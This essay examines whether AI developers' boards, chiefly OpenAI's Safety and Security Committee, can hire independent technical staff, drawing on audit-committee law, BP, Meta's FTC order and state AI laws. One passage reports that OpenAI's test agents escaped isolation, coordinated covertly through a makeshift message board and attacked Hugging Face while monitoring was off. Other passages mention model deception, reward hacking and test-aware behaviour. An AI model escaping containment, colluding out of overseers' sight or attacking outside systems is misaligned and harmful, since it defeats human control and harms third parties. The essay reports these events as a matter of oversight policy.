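Internal auditors check whether a company's controls work and whether its staff follow them. Internal audit is the one permanent function that commonly reports to a board committee in every industry. The NYSE requires listed companies to have an internal audit function, which they may outsource. It also requires the audit committee to meet separately with the internal auditors from time to time. Nasdaq proposed a similar requirement in 2013 and withdrew it after companies objected.

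The head of internal audit usually has two bosses. Under the standards of the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, the audit committee should approve the department's plan and budget and the hiring and removal of its head. A senior executive, preferably the chief executive, handles daily administration such as expenses and office space. These are professional standards, and the NYSE's rule does not itself give the committee a veto over dismissal. If a company ignores the standards, its finance chief may be able to dismiss the head of internal audit, even though internal audit checks the finance department.

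WorldCom's fraud is the best-known test of the two reporting lines. In June 2002 Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit, was investigating billions of dollars of ordinary costs that the company had recorded as investments. Scott Sullivan, the finance chief and her administrative boss, asked her to postpone the work. She went to the chairman of the audit committee instead, and before the end of the month WorldCom admitted that it had misreported $3.8 billion. An outside adviser would probably have taken longer to find this, because Cooper's team already had access to the accounting system. But the false entries had gone on for more than a year. Before this investigation, her department had mostly looked for ways to run the business better and left the accounts to the outside auditor, Andersen.

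BP's arrangements were more typical. Its general auditor reported to the audit committee every quarter, met it once in 2011 without executives present and spoke regularly with its chairman between meetings. The committee approved the audit programme and reviewed whether the audit department had enough people with the right skills. The department recruited from the rest of BP and supplied skilled staff to it. This brings in people who understand the business, but auditors may be reluctant to criticise managers they hope to work for later.

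Internal audit does not automatically cover engineering. BP audited process safety at its refineries before 2007. Baker and colleagues criticized those audits for relying on internal auditors, some of whom lacked adequate qualifications, and for concentrating on legal compliance. The auditors checked that BP had the required safety systems, but apparently not whether the systems made the refineries safer. A board that wants a technical judgment from its internal auditors has to add engineers to the audit team and ask the team a technical question.

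### Who could be dismissed, and by whom

| | BP's refinery expert | Boeing's 2024 adviser | Bank chief risk officer | Head of internal audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointed by | The board | Management | The bank | Management, often with the committee's approval |
| Status | Outsider | Outsider | Employee | Usually an employee |
| Paid by | BP, presumably | Boeing, presumably | The bank | The company |
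| Term | At least five years | One review | No fixed term | No fixed term |
| Access | Visits to all five refineries | Factories and checks on suppliers | Risks across the bank | Normally all records |
| Reports to | Board safety committee | Chief executive and board safety committee | Chief executive and risk committee | Audit committee and an executive |
| Published findings | Full yearly reports | Apparently no full report | Not normally | Not normally |
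| Could management dismiss the person? | Probably not without the board | Probably | Regulation YY does not forbid it | Depends on the company's rules |
| Did outsiders require the post? | The Baker panel recommended it | No | Yes | Yes, on the NYSE |

Wilson was the most independent of the four, but he probably knew the least about what was happening day to day. The employees have far better access, but they depend on management for much of their working lives. A board could combine independence with access by hiring an engineer as an employee, giving the engineer full access and letting only a committee dismiss the engineer. Bank regulators and the internal auditors' institute both recommend something like this in their own fields, but none of these cases involves an engineer with such an arrangement.

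Outside pressure seems to have mattered in most of these cases. BP appointed Wilson because of a panel that a federal agency had requested. Banks must have chief risk officers who report to a committee, although many had them before 2014. Boeing formed its committee voluntarily, but only after 346 people had died. Directors evidently find it hard to ask for an independent expert while things are going well, because the request then looks like an accusation.

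These few cases cannot show that such experts prevent disasters. Suppose a group of refineries has a 5 percent chance of a major accident each year. Its chance of going five years without one is about 77 percent, or about 88 percent if an expert halves the risk. Because these chances are so close, it would take records from many companies over many years to tell a very good expert from a useless one.

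Like the best-known internal investigations, BP and Boeing are unusual cases. A chemical company that had quietly employed an engineer for its safety committee since 1995 would be a better precedent, but it would have had little reason to publicize it. The two cases are more useful on practical questions. BP's experience shows that a large company can give a board's expert regular access to dangerous sites and publish the results for years without obvious harm to its business. It also shows that the expert can find gaps in what management tells the directors, which may be the strongest reason to have one.

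## What AI developers' boards have now

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can stop the release of a model, but the agreement that protects this power gives the committee no advisers, staff or budget of its own. The committee depends on the company's employees and, since late 2026, on outside assessors the company selected. Anthropic has a trust that elects directors, which is a different kind of power. Meta probably has the strongest arrangement of any large AI developer, though it covers privacy, and a federal regulator imposed it.

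### The law firm that reviewed Altman's dismissal

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, which later set up a for-profit subsidiary to run most of the business. On November 17, 2023, the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Hundreds of employees demanded his return, and he came back within days, with a mostly new board.

That board set up a committee of two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, to oversee a review of what had happened. They interviewed several law firms and chose two lawyers from WilmerHale, according to OpenAI (2023). WilmerHale is the successor to the firm that had advised Enron's investigating committee. OpenAI had no listed shares, so no SEC rule required any of this, and the committee could hire a firm because the board wanted it to.

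OpenAI announced in March 2024 that WilmerHale's lawyers had conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It published only a summary of the firm's review. According to the summary, quoted in Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024), the firm found that a breakdown in trust between Altman and the earlier board had led to his dismissal. On the committee's recommendation, the board expressed full confidence in Altman and gave him back his seat. Taylor told reporters that the earlier directors had acted in good faith and that their concerns had not been about product safety, security or finances, according to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024).

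Unlike Enron's audit committee in 2001, the committee chose its own firm. But Taylor and Summers had joined the board under the deal that brought Altman back, and outsiders cannot compare the summary of the review with the evidence. The review also dealt with a quarrel among executives and directors, so we can learn little from it about how the board would get technical advice.

### A committee that started inside management

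On May 28, 2024, OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee and gave it 90 days to review the company's safeguards. Four directors sat on the committee, including Sam Altman, the chief executive. Five senior employees also joined, including the chief scientist and the heads of security and of safety systems, so the people responsible for the safeguards helped review them.

OpenAI (2024) announced that the company would "retain and consult with" outside experts to help the committee. It named two former cybersecurity officials, John Carlin and Rob Joyce, who was already advising the company on security. The announcement did not give the committee the power to hire its own advisers, since nothing in it let the committee choose or dismiss these experts.

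The committee became independent of management that September, when Altman and the employees left it. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, a technology executive, Paul Nakasone, a retired general, and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) describes the new arrangements, under which the committee and the full board could delay a release until safety concerns had been dealt with.

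The committee's information still came from the company. OpenAI's leaders would brief it on the safety evaluations of major models, and it would receive regular technical reports and meet members of the safety and security teams. In the announcement, OpenAI promised more independent testing of its systems but did not mention advisers or staff for the committee.

The committee also gets involved late in the process. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, a group of OpenAI leaders recommends which safeguards a model needs. Senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the committee oversees the decision. So two groups of managers have usually defined the question before the directors see it. A test that both groups thought irrelevant may be missing from the briefing, even if nobody meant to hide it.

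Still, the committee has used its power. Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for more data had delayed others. He reported no resistance from the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by lawyers at two advocacy groups that is otherwise fairly critical of OpenAI, accepts this as evidence that the power is real. A committee with a technically expert chairman can learn a good deal from management by asking questions, but it is harder for it to ask about something nobody has mentioned.

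### What the attorneys general obtained

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with profit. The nonprofit kept control through a special class of shares. California and Delaware supervise charities, so OpenAI needed their attorneys general not to object. Both bargained with OpenAI over the committee's powers.

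The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed on October 27, keeps the committee at the nonprofit and contains these terms:

- a contract between the nonprofit and the company must give the committee an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security
- the committee can require safeguards, or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it
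- the committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, but can attend all its board and committee meetings
- the chair receives whatever information the company's directors regularly receive, and anything else they are given about AI safety and security
- on safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the financial interests of its shareholders

None of the memorandum's 28 paragraphs gives the committee its own lawyers, engineers, budget or staff. The information rights are generous, but they cover only what other directors see. If management leaves a failed test out of the company's board papers, these rights don't give the committee's chair another way to find it.

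Paragraph 13 comes closest to providing staff. It requires the company to supply the nonprofit, free of charge, with the services and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs for its mission, including access to research, models and company employees. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The company cannot end the arrangement without the nonprofit's written consent.

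This is in some ways better than an audit committee's position. An audit committee can hire an outside engineer, but Rule 10A-3 does not give that engineer access to the company's systems. OpenAI's nonprofit can ask for people who already know the systems, and the nonprofit's board makes the final decision. "Resources" might also include money for outside experts, though the examples in the paragraph are all things the company already has.

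This right has two weaknesses. First, it belongs to the nonprofit, not to the committee, and most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board. If the committee wanted ten engineers and the company offered two, much the same people would be settling the dispute on both sides. Second, an engineer on loan would presumably remain an employee of the company, with a manager and career prospects there. Internal auditors have the same difficulty when they expect to return to the departments they audit.

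Paragraph 20 of the memorandum lets the California Attorney General hire experts at his sole discretion to review certain major transactions, such as a change of control, and requires the nonprofit to pay their reasonable costs. This power and the funding for it belong to the state rather than to the board, and they don't extend to the safety of models.

Delaware's commitments are similar. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the committee's power to halt releases, the chair's right to information and the nonprofit's access to company employees and technology, but does not list any advisers for the committee. Attorney General Kathy Jennings had hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis, for her own review.

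The committee may have more power than these documents show. Its authority comes from a resolution that the nonprofit's board adopted on September 15, 2024, which OpenAI had not published when Not For Private Gain reviewed its compliance. The resolution could easily contain a clause about advisers, since such clauses are common in charters. If it doesn't, the board could add one at its next meeting, though it would have to tell California in advance if the change to the committee's authority was material.

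### Plenty of money and no visible staff

The nonprofit could afford experts. Not For Private Gain values its stake in the company at close to $200 billion, and in March 2026 the nonprofit announced plans to spend at least $1 billion over the next year. If the committee employed 20 engineers at $1 million a year each, they would cost $20 million a year, or 2 percent of that $1 billion.

As of September 2026, however, the review found no public evidence that the nonprofit had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company. It had hired people for grantmaking and general operations but had no chief executive. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the nonprofit was a grantmaking organization and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". The review rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the promise of staff and resources.

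That rating may be too harsh. The agreement under which the company provides this support is unpublished, so the committee could be getting undisclosed help. Taylor was answering a question about staff for safety research, and a committee can oversee research without doing any. The review also treats the whole restructuring as a major loss for the public. But OpenAI could settle the matter with one sentence in a public report and had not done so.

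The question became more pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be separate had found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 of them took part in the attack.

Warning signs preceded the attack. Agents had been using an improvised message board since May 12. On June 27 OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server, and three days later the company resumed the tests. OpenAI had systems for monitoring its models' written reasoning, but they were not running on these tests. After the attack, OpenAI took about a week to realize its own models were responsible.

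Nobody has said publicly whether the committee heard about any of this before July. OpenAI said that the committee would oversee the investigation, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a short investigation of their own in August. An engineer working for the committee might have read the June 27 advice and asked why stopping was not required. Or the engineer might have agreed with it, since OpenAI's specialists had more context and still misjudged the danger. Either way, the committee would have had a second person's review while the test could still have been stopped.

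On September 9 Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher, announced that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the committee. He estimates a 15 percent chance that people will permanently lose control of AI in the next three years. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify.

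Christiano also seems to be the second director to sit only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI had promised to have a second within a year of the restructuring, although California's text calls for a "current" director, which might mean someone who was already on the board in October 2025. With Christiano and Kolter, the committee has two members who can read a technical report critically, which BP's board did not have before the Texas City explosion. The committee can therefore make much better use of technical experts, but it still needs them, because directors work part-time and neither of them can go through thousands of test records between meetings.

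### Assessors inside OpenAI

On September 12, 2026, after Anthropic made a similar pledge, Altman promised to let independent evaluators work inside OpenAI with access like an employee's. Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). The company wanted time to fix problems before an assessor published them.

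The first agreements followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated November 16, names four assessors:

- Apollo Research, which studies whether models work covertly against their developers
- METR, which tests what models can do and whether they misbehave
- Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that examines how models behave
- Goodfire, a company that analyses what happens inside models

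Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the pilot's terms. Transluce's staff have six weeks at OpenAI, starting in early December, to judge how well the company's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (when a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted).

OpenAI chose Transluce and must approve each member of its team. It can screen them for security, confidentiality or conflict-of-interest problems. OpenAI supplies the devices, workspace and computing power, but Transluce accepts no payment. Transluce therefore has less to lose by annoying OpenAI, although it hopes for a larger assessment in early 2027, which would need OpenAI's cooperation.

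The staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw reasoning. They can also see selected tests, many records of earlier training and test runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions. The right to publish refusals is valuable because it makes refusing more awkward for OpenAI.

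Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. OpenAI also forbids Transluce to publish results about internal-only models, but the committee will get the complete findings. If Transluce found that an internal model was deceiving its testers, the public report would omit this, and the committee might be the only body outside management to learn of it.

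Transluce can also take disputes over access, redactions or other conditions to the committee. It normally starts with its contact at OpenAI and then goes to executives and the committee, but it can approach the committee directly if that isn't enough. The published terms do not specify whether the committee can order the company to grant access. The pilot is also short, so a two-week appeal would take up a third of it.

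This is a gain for a committee without staff, which now gets technical findings that management did not write, from people who have been inside the company. But the committee did not pick Transluce or set its question, and Transluce's agreement is with the company. BP's safety committee had a stronger position because it approved Duane Wilson's work plan every year. OpenAI's committee could ask for something similar, perhaps starting with the larger assessment planned for 2027.

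In another pilot, Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months, under what *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls scoped rules of access. The team will examine whether training rewards models for undermining their own controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. In its own pilot, METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, and will set its own priorities within the agreed access. The findings of Goodfire's pilot are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

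### The critics and OpenAI's answer

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz is pleased that OpenAI is running the pilots, since nobody forced it to, and thinks it picked credible partners. But in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that the pilots fall short of what Altman promised in September. He is clearly right at least about Transluce, which describes its own access as not comparable to an employee's.

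He also thinks Goodfire's pilot looks a lot like contract work. That seems fair, since the assessment's main readers are the company's researchers, though such work may make the models safer. He cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

Under an unusual restriction in its terms, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo would have to find the logs or get OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited the conclusions. The rule is sensible because employees can be mistaken in casual conversation, but it gives OpenAI some control over the kind of evidence that most often exposes a problem.

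By early December, Apollo had said that OpenAI narrowed its pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers from the group Nightingale thought the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

OpenAI says the pilots are a first phase and fulfil commitments it made under an agreement called the White House Accord. In its announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, it emphasizes that assessors get some of the same resources as its researchers, including source code, training data and conversations with the engineers responsible. It tailors access to each assessment. OpenAI holds some of the most valuable software in the world, so it has good reason not to give outsiders full access at the start. The assessors also thought the terms were good enough to sign. Apollo and Transluce both secured the right to explain publicly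 how the limits affected their work, so their reports should show whether the access was sufficient. If the 2027 assessment has the same limits, the critics' interpretation will look much stronger.

### Three dismissed safety employees

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later they wrote to the committee and to the company's internal Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. Their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni), gives their account of what happened.

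They deny leaking information to the press about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. Both say their contacts with outsiders were part of their jobs and within the norms of the time. Balesni reports coordinating with board members and senior executives and removing sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting, asked the IT department to remove that access, and then accidentally opened a sensitive message. According to the letter, she reported this within minutes.

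The company's case appears in the letter only through these denials. It concerns unauthorized contact with outsiders and access to confidential information. The letter also mentions a rumour about a shared board memo, which the three say nobody had raised with them, and it does not separate OpenAI's stated reasons from what colleagues were repeating. If the employees did share confidential material without permission, most companies would consider that grounds for dismissal, whatever the motive. The letter acknowledges that policies on outside contacts were still being written during the investigation, which could explain why both sides thought they were following the rules.

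Whichever account is right, the committee has a problem because it learns about safety largely from people like these three, whom management can dismiss. Korbak and colleagues claim that the dismissals have made their former coworkers afraid to speak. They are not neutral, but any sudden dismissal seems likely to make the remaining employees somewhat less candid. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise about embedded assessors and to write clear rules for working with outside safety organizations. Such rules would also help the committee, because employees are more likely to speak when they know what they are allowed to say.

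*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, published by The Next Web on October 31, reported that twenty House Democrats had written to Altman asking OpenAI to protect whistleblowers and to keep a pause on its models until independent oversight existed (Constantin, 2026). The first agreements with embedded assessors came two weeks later, though Altman had promised them before the dismissals.

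### Anthropic's trust and its listing

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is also a public benefit corporation. In 2023 it described its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special class of stock that lets it elect a growing number of directors, up to a majority of the board. A large enough supermajority of the other stockholders can change the trust without the trustees' consent. Christiano was one of the first five trustees and left in 2024.

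The trust's main power is to elect directors. That could matter more than any clause about advisers, because directors elected by the trust can form a safety committee, staff it with engineers and give it a budget. But until the board does so, these directors may depend on management's account of a model as much as any other director does.

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, management brings in the outsiders. In the October 2024 version, the chief executive and a designated officer decided whether a model's safeguards were sufficient. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision, the underlying report and any outside feedback with the board and the trust. The company would also commission an outside review about once a year of whether it had followed its own procedures. The trust therefore received outside reviews that the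 company had commissioned. A new version in February 2026 introduced regular risk reports, some of which are subject to outside review. The Responsible Scaling Policy is still a company policy, and Anthropic has rewritten it several times.

The Nasdaq listing in November 2026 brings in the SEC's rules, including the audit committee's power to hire its own advisers. It is unclear whether the trust would make Anthropic a controlled company, because the test counts votes for directors, while the trust has the right to fill particular seats. If it did, only the compensation committee's power to hire advisers would be at risk.

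Going public does not give a company's safety committee the power to hire its own lawyers and experts. OpenAI's for-profit company reportedly plans to go public in 2027 or sooner, but that would not help the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit.

### Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta

Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are all listed on Nasdaq, so their audit committees have the same power to hire advisers. The companies differ in the committees that no listing rule covers.

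Microsoft's board has an Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee that oversees the company's work on responsible AI. In a 2025 settlement with shareholders who had sued over its antitrust troubles, Alphabet agreed to create a separate board committee for risk and compliance and to spend $500 million on compliance over ten years. That committee deals mainly with breaches of law, and a dangerous model may not break any law. Either committee can hire technical experts if its charter or the board allows it.

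Meta's privacy committee has much firmer backing. In July 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, announced a $5 billion penalty against the company, then called Facebook, for misleading users about their control over their data. The FTC's order also required the board to create a privacy committee of independent directors. The company had to appoint compliance officers, approved by the committee, to run its privacy programme. Only the committee could remove them, so Mark Zuckerberg could not, even though he controls a majority of shareholder votes.

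The order also required an outside assessor, whom the FTC can approve or remove. The assessor must do its own sampling and testing, without relying mainly on management's assurances, and must report to the committee every quarter. The committee therefore hears from permanent staff whom management can't dismiss and from an outsider who has checked their work.

This arrangement is closer to board technical staff than anything at OpenAI or Anthropic. But the compliance officers are part of the company and run a programme, so they are not the committee's own investigators. They also deal with personal data, which covers AI when a model is trained on users' posts but not when someone uses it to attack a computer network. Meta accepted the arrangement only to settle a case with its regulator.

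### Who can hire technical experts

| Who decides | Which experts | Who pays | What kind of obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | None under the California memorandum, though its unpublished mandate may allow some | Not specified | None known |
| OpenAI's nonprofit board | Company employees on request, and anyone it chooses to hire | The company for its employees, the nonprofit for its own hires | Contract and agreement with California for the employees, the board's choice for the rest |
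| California Attorney General | Experts to review certain major transactions | The nonprofit | Agreement with OpenAI |
| OpenAI's management | Embedded assessors | OpenAI covers Transluce's computing and workspace but pays no fee | Pilot agreements |
| Anthropic's management | Outside reviewers under its scaling policy | Presumably Anthropic | Company policy |
| Audit committee of any listed developer | Advisers it needs for its duties, mainly on the accounts | The company | SEC rule and listing rule |
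| Risk or policy committees at Alphabet and Microsoft | Those the charter or the board allows | The company, if the board agrees | Mainly the board's own decision |
| Meta's privacy committee | Approves and removes privacy compliance officers | Meta | FTC order |

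## Whether the power could support permanent technical staff at an AI developer

The power to hire advisers would give an AI developer's board only limited help in building a permanent technical staff. Federal law lets an audit committee choose its advisers and makes the company pay them. It does not give those advisers a right of access to models, test logs or employees, and it does not give a safety committee the same power. No court or regulator seems to have ruled on whether the power covers engineers who work for a board year after year, so any answer has to be inferred from the wording of the rules and from similar arrangements elsewhere.

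### Six things the staff would need

The engineers' work has to fall within the power. Engineers probably count as "other advisers" under Rule 10A-3, but it is less clear that an audit committee's duties extend to the safety of a model. For example, the complaints procedure that the committee must set up covers only accounting, internal accounting controls and auditing, according to the eCFR, so an employee who thinks a model is dangerous can't rely on it.

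State law may have slightly strengthened the case for permanent technical staff. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and allows a civil penalty if the developer doesn't follow it. Following the framework is now a matter of legal compliance, which many boards assign to the audit committee. A committee with that task could reasonably say it needs engineers. But the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, which would barely affect the accounts of a company with billions in revenue. The argument therefore depends on the committee's charter and on a broad reading of "its duties".

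The engineers also need to stay for years to follow successive models. The rule lets a committee "engage" advisers, a word that suits contractors better than employees. A committee could sign a one-year contract with an engineering firm and renew it indefinitely, since the rule sets no time limit. To hire employees, the committee would need authority from the board, which Delaware law allows the board to give. That authority would be easy to draft, because the SEC's rule for mutual fund directors already lists employees alongside advisers.

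The rule lets the committee set the amount of funding for advisers' pay and ordinary administrative expenses, but testing a large model also takes a lot of computing power. The committee could not readily buy this elsewhere, since no developer wants its most valuable model on somebody else's machines. In practice the engineers would need time on the company's own servers, which management allocates and which the company's researchers also want.

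The biggest gap is that Rule 10A-3 has no provision on access to records, systems or staff. Accountants working for an audit committee can probably manage without one most of the time, because a finance chief who refuses to show them the books arouses suspicion. But an AI developer has legitimate reasons to restrict access to a model, above all the risk of theft.

Section 220 of the Delaware Code lets an individual director inspect the company's books and records for a purpose related to the job. Test results and logs are probably records, but it is doubtful whether a model is one, and a director whom management refuses may have to sue. Illinois's new *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) gives much stronger access rights, but to outside auditors rather than boards. Under the act, the auditor "shall be granted access to all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. A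 committee's charter could copy that wording.

Protection from dismissal depends on how the committee hires the engineers. Management cannot end an outside firm's contract, because the contract is with the committee. An employee is more exposed, unless the charter reserves dismissal to the committee, but has some protection under California's SB 53. The Act forbids retaliation against a "covered employee" who reports a breach of the Act or a serious danger from a catastrophic risk. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which would almost certainly include an engineer on the payroll with that job but probably not an outside adviser. If the engineer sued and showed that the report contributed to the dismissal, the developer would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the engineer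 anyway.

SB 53 has another consequence for board staff, which the legislature may not have intended. It protects a covered employee who takes such a problem to another covered employee with authority to investigate it. If the charter gave the committee's engineers that authority, a safety researcher who confided in them would have the same protection as one who went to the state's attorney general, but one who confided in an outside consultant probably would not. This is a good reason to put the engineers on the payroll, particularly at OpenAI, where three dismissed safety employees have claimed that their former colleagues are afraid to speak. The protection there might also depend on whether the company or the nonprofit employed the engineers.

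Finally, the engineers need someone to report their findings to. A committee's own adviser naturally reports to the committee. The rule doesn't provide for the findings to go any further, and it doesn't stop the committee from agreeing to let management see a draft first.

Existing arrangements already supply most of what Rule 10A-3 leaves out, but in different places and for different people.

| Need | What Rule 10A-3 gives an audit committee | An arrangement that goes further |
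|---|---|---|
| Scope | Engineers probably, model safety probably not | OpenAI's safety committee can halt a model's release |
| Permanence | Outside advisers, probably not employees | Mutual fund directors can hire employees |
| Budget | Advisers' pay, in the amount the committee sets | OpenAI provides computing power to an outside assessor |
| Access | Nothing | Illinois auditors can see all materials reasonably necessary |
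| Protection from dismissal | The committee controls its own contracts | Only Meta's privacy committee can remove the company's privacy compliance officers |
| Channel for findings | Reports to the committee | BP published its refinery expert's reports in full |

### What state AI laws require of boards

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most powerful AI models, and none gives a board committee its own advisers. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of its law on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed in July. All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and put their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual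 revenue.

All three come closest to the subject in requiring a large developer's published framework to describe its "internal governance practices" for carrying the framework out. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires this description "in detail" but sets no minimum for the practices themselves. A developer could comply by describing either a safety committee with twenty engineers or a monthly meeting of vice presidents.

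Directors get some information under SB 53. A large developer must have a process for covered employees to report dangers anonymously. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses of wrongdoing. Illinois has a similar requirement, but New York has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

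These quarterly reports could be very useful to a committee with technical staff. Without staff, a director who reads that a monitoring system failed for a week can ask only the managers responsible for it. The officers see the report when the directors do, so they can have an explanation ready.

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent outsider every year to audit their compliance, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls a significant step beyond the other two states. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not tie the fee to the result. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking. It must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

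Illinois left the choice of auditor to "the developer", which may well mean management. Congress gave that choice to a board committee for financial audits in 2002, and Illinois could have done the same for AI audits with one more sentence. A board can also voluntarily resolve that its safety committee will choose the AI auditor and receive the full report. The report must assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the developer has empowered the senior people responsible for them, so an auditor might use it to comment on a committee that has no technical help.

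### The case for building on the power

In *Captured Boards* (2017), law professors Nili and Kastiel proposed something like board staff for companies in general, which they called a "board suite". It was meant to address "informational capture", in which independent directors lack time and adequate resources and so remain dependent on management, even if they pass every formal test of independence (summarized in LexBlog's *How Independent Are Independent Directors*, 2017). Their argument seems to apply more strongly to AI developers than to most companies, because the technology changes faster and fewer outsiders understand it.

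The adviser power is a convenient place to start because directors and their lawyers already know it. Audit committees at listed companies have had it for more than twenty years without any sign that it paralysed management. Extending it would not require legislation or a new kind of legal body. A developer's board could amend its safety committee's charter at the next meeting, copying the audit committee's clauses on advisers and funding and adding clauses on employees and access.

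The federal requirement that a company pay for a committee's advisers covers only the audit committee. A safety committee could still copy the law's tested wording and cite it as a precedent, which would make its request for similar rights look ordinary. That may matter a good deal in a boardroom, where asking for rights the audit committee already has sounds less like an accusation.

Unlike investigators or yearly auditors, permanent staff would also be there when decisions are made, such as OpenAI's decision to resume testing shortly before the Hugging Face attack.

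### Three objections

Directors who don't understand a subject may not know what to ask their advisers. For example, a director who has never heard that models can behave differently when they recognize a test will not think to ask an engineer to check for it. Mulé and Elson (2014), in *A new kind of captured board*, warned of the "management knowledge-captured board" and stressed the need for independent directors who know the industry. Columbia Business School's *Rethinking the Boardroom* similarly describes "significant oversight blind spots" and recommends continuing education and specialized expertise.

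This objection is strong against a law firm or consultant who answers only the question in the engagement letter, but weaker against permanent staff, who can raise a problem that no director has thought of. Expert directors are not a complete solution either. *Specialist Directors* (Nili and Shapira, 2024) uses data on the trend towards directors with narrow expertise and interviews with members of nominating committees, and concludes that the change is not necessarily good for corporate governance. Its concern is mainly with experts on environmental and social matters, but a board with one AI expert might leave the whole subject to that person.

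Mulé and Elson could still reasonably object that directors who can't judge a technical report from management can't judge one from their own engineers either, and might become dependent on different people. If the two reports disagree, a director without technical training can at least see where to start asking questions. But a committee probably needs at least one member who can tell when the staff are wrong. OpenAI's committee has two such members and no known staff, so it would be a good place to try combining expert members with permanent staff.

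The objection about secrecy is harder to answer, because engineers who are paid by the company and have promised it confidentiality can't give outsiders the verifiable results by which Paul Christiano wants them to judge developers. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo Research has better terms in its pilot at OpenAI. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Board staff would have no such right to publish unless their charter gave it to them.

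Defenders of board staff can reply that the staff's job is to inform directors, not the public. Some directors can stop a release, and management may show the staff more because they can't publish what they see. A charter could also require a yearly public summary. BP published its expert's reports for years, and some were unflattering. Still, a board that expects a lawsuit will want a bland summary, and readers couldn't tell what it left out. If the aim is public trust, the critics are right that board staff are the wrong way to get it.

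The Illinois legislature evidently preferred outside audits. The case for them is that an auditor with a statutory right of access, no stake in the company and a duty to produce a report for publication already has most of what board staff would have to negotiate for. An outside auditor is also less likely than board staff to grow fond of the people whose work they check.

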